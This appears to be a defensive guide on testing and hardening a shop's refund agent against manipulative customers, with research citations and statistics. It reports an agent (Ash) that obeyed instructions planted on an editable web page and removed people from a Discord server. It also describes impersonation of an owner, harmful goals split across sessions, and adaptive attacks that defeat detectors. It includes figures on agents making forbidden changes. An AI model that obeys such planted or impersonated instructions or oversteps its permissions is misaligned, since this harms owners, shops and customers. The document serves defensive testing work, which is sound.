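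The study is exploratory and reports individual cases. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate how often agents fail, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner without success before this attempt worked. The team also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for use by several people. The case shows how a new session can remove a defence that worked in the old one, but not how likely a shop's agent is to make the same mistake.

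Giving each person a separate session wouldn't have prevented it. Ash's private channel had a separate conversation, but nothing outside the model checked who was allowed to give orders there. OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one shared session by default and recommends separate sessions when several people can write to the agent. Its documentation describes separate sessions as a boundary between conversations, not between administrators.

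Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. Code that checks the sender's ID against the owner's before running any administrative command would be safer, because a model can misapply an instruction. The shop's login similarly verifies customers' identities before giving them access to their accounts.

Another case in the study shows that a check must not rely on the channel it is meant to verify. A researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and said that a thief had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the story. But they confirmed their decision by messaging the Discord account to ask whether it still belonged to their owner, and a thief would also have said yes.

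A link saved in an agent's memory is also a risk if someone untrustworthy can edit the document it points to. A researcher persuaded Ash to write a set of rules with him and save a link to them in its memory. The rules were on a web page that he could edit, so he could add instructions later. Ash refused about half of the time at first, but complied in every case after he reworded the instructions. It even removed people from the Discord server.

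### What to carry into the next session

Starting a fresh session discards the false premises, small agreements and leading questions that a manipulative customer has built up. A refund request without a photo then looks more suspicious than it would after ten friendly messages about exceptions.

But the agent's suspicion disappears as well, and the customer gets another try. If each try has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent tries have a 64% chance of at least one success. Tries within one conversation are rarely independent, since a firm refusal usually ended CRAFT's attacks. Tries in sessions that share nothing are much closer to independent, so strict isolation can help a patient attacker.

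*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) says that agent security "still resets to zero every session". It cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced an agent over many sessions that it was doing authorised security testing. *Magnet* (2026) divided harmful goals into smaller requests and sent them to separate sessions. This worked on some models, which the paper says justifies monitoring each user or account as a whole.

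The shop can do this without bringing back the old conversation. For each refused request, blocked call or alarm, the software stores the account, order, action, reason and time. Code reads these entries when a new session begins, and the model never sees them. The entries record what the customer tried, but not how she framed it. *APPA* (2026) similarly separates labels that apply to one line of an agent's work from a shared log of events that nobody can rewrite.

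Suppose an employee takes over any refund request that the agent has already refused three times. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time then gets at most three tries against the agent, so its overall chance of success falls from 64% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Counting refusals helps only with decisions that depend on judgement, since repeated tries don't weaken a limit enforced in code.

Opening a new account doesn't reset the count for a refund, because the new account doesn't own the order. A customer with ten accounts and an order on each could still make 30 tries. The shop could connect such accounts by payment card or delivery address, but this would also connect the accounts of flatmates and relatives.

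### Privacy and shared accounts

Every entry is also a record of a customer's behaviour, and some will be wrong. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest conversations and its errors are independent, a loyal customer who contacts the shop ten times each year has an 18% annual chance of at least one false alarm, but only a 1.6% chance of two or more. A single alarm in an earlier session should therefore have no effect on later ones.

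Several people may also use the same account. If a teenager argues with the agent about headphones, his mother shouldn't have more trouble returning a kettle. Counting refund attempts separately for each order mostly prevents this. A stranger who gets into the account could also collect refusals to cause trouble for its owner. The count should therefore be used only to pass the decision to an employee, never to refuse the refund or close the account.

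Like the hand-off note, the entries should state events and leave out judgements. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a refund agent that can read a customer's "critical" risk level, her place on a watchlist and internal notes about her past refunds. The policy tells the agent to refuse her because of this information but not to reveal it. A persuasive customer might get the agent to reveal it anyway, which is a good reason to keep such data out of the agent's context. An employee also can't check a label like "critical", but can look up and correct an entry like "refund call blocked on 3 May, total over $200".

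The shop needs to keep an order's refund entries for only 30 days after delivery. After that, the date check blocks every further attempt on the order, so the software can delete the count.

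## Testing whether the defences hold

Somebody at the shop has to approve the agent before customers can use it, and they will learn very little from watching it refuse a few bad requests. Two tests give better evidence. One checks the hard boundaries without any language model, and the other runs the complete system with both manipulative and honest customers.

### A script in place of the model

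The first test assumes that a customer has already persuaded the model to attempt any action. On a test copy of the system, the shop replaces the model with a script that requests every action the policy forbids, sending its tool calls through the same software the model uses. The tester then checks the database, and the system fails if it contains even one forbidden change.

A script that sends tool calls directly can test the hard boundary without a clever attacker. Apart from getting a promise from the model, the most a persuasive customer can do is make it call a tool. The boundary never reads the conversation, so if it blocks a call from the script, it will block the same call from the model. Each call needs only one run, unless several arrive together, because timing can then affect the result.

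The script tests each condition in the shop's refund table with a value just inside the limit and one just outside, such as deliveries 30 and 31 days ago. It also tries other customers' orders. Of the forbidden calls Sankar and colleagues recorded on τ²-bench, 268 acted on something the customer didn't own, and 338 made a change without the customer's confirmation.

Testing calls one at a time isn't enough. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the sequence breaks the policy, for example because several amounts add up to a total the policy forbids. The script therefore requests refunds of $60, $80 and $90 on one order, sends two $150 refunds at the same moment, uses an approval token twice, and repeats each blocked call immediately. It also runs with the order database switched off.

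Repeating a blocked call immediately would expose a gap in PolicyGuide (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a successor to PolicyGuard that guides an agent through the steps of a procedure. PolicyGuide removes the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then stops blocking until the next message. Kang, Yu and Hwang acknowledge that an agent can get through by ignoring the guidance and repeating the call at once. The system also lets the agent continue if the verifier fails. PolicyGuide is therefore not a hard boundary, though this behaviour may be acceptable in a guide.

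Whoever writes the test cases should work from the policy, not the code. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the airline policy into 16 rules, which gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written cases. The rules omitted a ban on paying for flight changes with travel certificates. The test revealed this because its expected answers came from a separate set of rules that a person had checked. If the model had also written the tests, they might have had the same gap.

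### Simulated customers with a goal

The script can't show whether the agent will refund an intact kettle, promise something false or turn away an honest customer. To test that, the shop needs simulated customers who, like CRAFT's, know the policy and have a specific goal. Each also has an order and knows facts the agent can't see, such as whether the kettle is really cracked. The tester counts refunds in the database and reads the transcripts for promises.

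Kang and colleagues ran CRAFT against GPT 5.4 on its 20 airline tasks, four times each. The attacks succeeded in 16 of 80 runs (20.0%) without a guard, 10 of 80 (12.5%) with PolicyGuard and 7 of 80 (8.7%) with PolicyGuide, so the two guards are only three runs apart. Kang and colleagues credit PolicyGuide with preventing 91.3% of the attacks, but 80% had failed without any guard.

Half of the simulated customers should be honest, because an agent that refuses everything never takes a forbidden action and would pass a test with only dishonest customers. ToolGuard blocked many legitimate changes in Kang and colleagues' earlier experiment, yet with it Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused correctly in every try on all 24 tasks that required refusal. The shop can write its scenarios in pairs that have the same kettle and the same request and differ only in whether the customer is telling the truth.

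The result also depends on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% when it had the full query budget. More capable attacking models also did better. A success rate therefore means little without the attacking model and the number of tries.

A defence may withstand a simulated attacker only because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) reports that an automated attacker made no progress against its defence in most configurations, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. The shop should first run its simulated attackers against a copy of the agent with the checks and the detector switched off. If they fail there too, their failure against the full system is not evidence that the defences work.

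### What zero violations show

Suppose the full system completes n independent runs without a forbidden action. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 test conversations without breaking the policy, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is just under 1%. An agent that breaks the policy in 1% of conversations would still pass this test about one time in 20.

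Lower limits require many more runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that for sufficiently rare harms no feasible number of passive tests is enough. She recommends attacks that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. She also rejects the view that clean results are worthless. With 520 prompts and a suspected harm rate of 1%, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one.

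The formula requires independent runs, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Suppose the shop's 300 runs consist of 75 scenarios with four runs each. If the agent handles a scenario correctly once, it will probably do so again, so a repeat adds less information than a new scenario. A common approximation is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as 120, and the upper limit is about 2.5%. If repeats always gave the same result, they would count as 75, and the limit would be 3.9%.

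If the shop faces 1,000 manipulation attempts a year, an upper limit of 1% on the success rate allows for 10 successes, and a limit of 3.9% allows for 39. If each success costs at most $200, the shop could lose up to $2,000 in the first case and $7,800 in the second. Even 10 stolen accounts would be too many, so the shop relies on the script to test email changes.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports two upper limits for a result with no observed rejections. The limit on the rejection rate was 4.95% if the coding solutions were independent. The solutions came from only 25 tasks, however, and the limit on the share of tasks with a rejection was 11.29%.

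The shop should therefore write 300 different scenarios and run each once. Even then, the limit applies only to customers like the simulated ones, and real customers may lie more convincingly.

### Near misses

A run can also end correctly by luck. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a traveller asks to cancel a flight she says she booked this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. If she told the truth, the database ends up correct and the test records a success, even though the agent would also have cancelled the flight if she had lied. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near miss, or latent failure.

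A run is a near miss if the final result was correct but the agent made a state-changing call without first doing a required lookup or an equivalent one. To find near misses, researchers take each state-changing call in a recorded conversation and run ToolGuard's code for that tool, which shows which facts the agent needed to look up. They then check whether the agent had already done so.

They tested six models on a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks, with 200 runs per model. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed something, or 4% to 8.5% of all runs:

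| Model | Runs with a policy violation | Near misses, all runs | Near misses, runs with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 12.0% | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.5% | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 18.2% | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% | 6.1% | 8.4% |

GPT-5 chat had the fewest outright violations but the most near misses, so counting only violations would have made it look the safest.

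These rates depend on the method used to search for lookups. Human annotators found near misses in 7% of all Claude Sonnet 4 runs, while search code written by GPT-5.1 Codex flagged them in 17%. The published rates use code written by Claude Sonnet 4, which matched the human labels. An operator that automates this count should check a sample by hand.

The measure also doesn't detect when an agent looks something up and then ignores the answer, which *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) found among failed runs. It also doesn't check whether the agent followed a longer procedure in order. Kang and colleagues checked this on telecom tasks, using rules that two of them had first written independently. Only 35.4% of the unguarded agent's successful runs followed every required step.

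The shop's refund function looks up the delivery date itself, so an agent can't cause a late refund by forgetting to check it. Near misses matter for the conditions that the shop leaves to the model. If a simulated customer's kettle really is cracked but the agent refunds it without asking for the required photo, the tester should count a near miss.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their attackers had a large computing budget and could adjust each new attempt based on how the defence had responded. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

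Four of the 12 defences were detectors that flag suspicious text. Three failed against more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%. The attackers received each detector's confidence score, which a shop should never show to customers. Still, human contestants also produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The shop should therefore ask people to attack its agent as well, starting with the employees who handle complaints, because they have heard most of the stories customers tell.

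A detector's reported recall thus measures how well it catches attackers who aren't trying to avoid it. If the shop's detector catches 90% of simulated manipulators, it may catch far fewer real ones once customers exchange tips. The reported false-alarm rate is more reliable because honest customers have no reason to adapt, but it still depends on the test conversations resembling theirs. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors limited but useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. The shop can use one for that purpose, but should calculate its possible losses as if the detector caught nobody.

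Later results are similar, though the gaps vary in size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that learned to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

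That supports putting checks in code, but developers have mostly tested such checks against fixed attacks too, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran an adaptive attack on Progent, which applies set rules to each tool call. Progent reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers treat this result as a single data point because they tested one small model with one hand-written attack template, and the attacks came from planted instructions rather than a customer.

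An attacker can't change the result of a fixed rule by persuasion, but can still look for a tool call that the rules mistakenly allow. Whenever a tester or customer finds one, the shop should add it to the script.

### The shop's acceptance table

All the numbers in this table are constructed. Each upper limit is the 95% limit for independent runs, and each scenario runs once.

| Test | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
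|---|---|---|---|
| Script: 140 forbidden calls and sequences | None goes through | 0 | Pass |
| Script: 60 permitted calls | All go through | 60 | Pass |
| 300 manipulative customers, checks and detector off | At least 60 succeed | 96 | Pass |
| The same 300, all defences on | Undeserved refunds: upper limit at most 5% | 5 (1.7%, upper limit 3.5%) | Pass |
| The same 300, only the detector off | Undeserved refunds: upper limit at most 7.5% | 11 (3.7%, upper limit 6.0%) | Pass |
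| 300 honest customers | Wrongly refused: upper limit at most 5% | 9 (3.0%, upper limit 5.2%) | **Fail** |
| 120 justified refunds for damage | Near misses, with no photo requested: upper limit at most 10% | 5 (4.2%, upper limit 8.6%) | Pass |
| 1,000 recorded honest conversations | False alarms: upper limit at most 2% | 10 (1.0%, upper limit 1.7%) | Pass |

The third row shows that the simulated attackers are competent. The 7.5% limit in the fifth row comes from the shop's budget. The shop is willing to lose $15,000 a year to undeserved refunds, which is what 1,000 attempts at $200 each would cost if 7.5% succeeded. At the measured upper limit of 6.0%, the loss would be $12,000.

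The agent doesn't get approval, because it may be turning away more than 5% of honest customers. The team shouldn't simply add conversations until the figure passes, since with enough attempts it will pass by chance. The team reads the nine transcripts and finds that the agent kept rejecting carriers' damage reports, which the policy accepts as evidence. It corrects the instructions and repeats the customer tests with new scenarios, because the old ones were used to fix the agent and would now overstate its performance.

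### After launch

Approval covers one version of the model, the policy and the tools. As ToolGuard's mixed results showed, a good result with one model may not carry over to the next. The script takes minutes and can run after every change. The customer tests should run again whenever the model, its instructions or the policy changes. The shop should ask its model provider for a fixed version, because the provider could otherwise change the model without the shop knowing. After a policy change, somebody has to update the expected answers as well as the code.

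Once the agent is in use, the software logs every denied call with the account, the order, the arguments, the rule that blocked it and the versions of the model and policy. A sudden rise in denials may mean that users have found a new story that persuades the agent, or that an update has made it more likely to attempt forbidden calls. A fall to zero is also worrying, because the check may have stopped running. The shop can test for this by sending a forbidden refund request on a dummy account every hour and raising an alert if it succeeds.

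Denied calls don't show mistakes that got through, but the shop can find some of those by running automated checks on its logged conversations. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks recorded runs against them. Faults in the surrounding software need attention first. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) warns that structural defects in newly deployed systems can hide the errors that monitors are meant to detect. For example, if the order lookup often returns nothing, refusals will rise for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

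The shop also needs alerts for unusual numbers of sensitive actions. With 10,000 email changes a year, it expects about 27 a day. If the changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, an alert set at 45 a day would go off by chance about once every 800 days. Real traffic rises after holidays and password leaks, so the shop should set the threshold from its own logs. Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

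A thief who takes over five accounts a day would stay below that alert. The shop should also search every day for changes that should never happen, such as a new email address without a record of step-up authentication or a refund total above $200 without an approval, and raise an alert if it finds even one. The employee on call should be able to switch off the affected tool without waiting to learn the cause, since the Instagram breach was discovered 44 days after its listed start.
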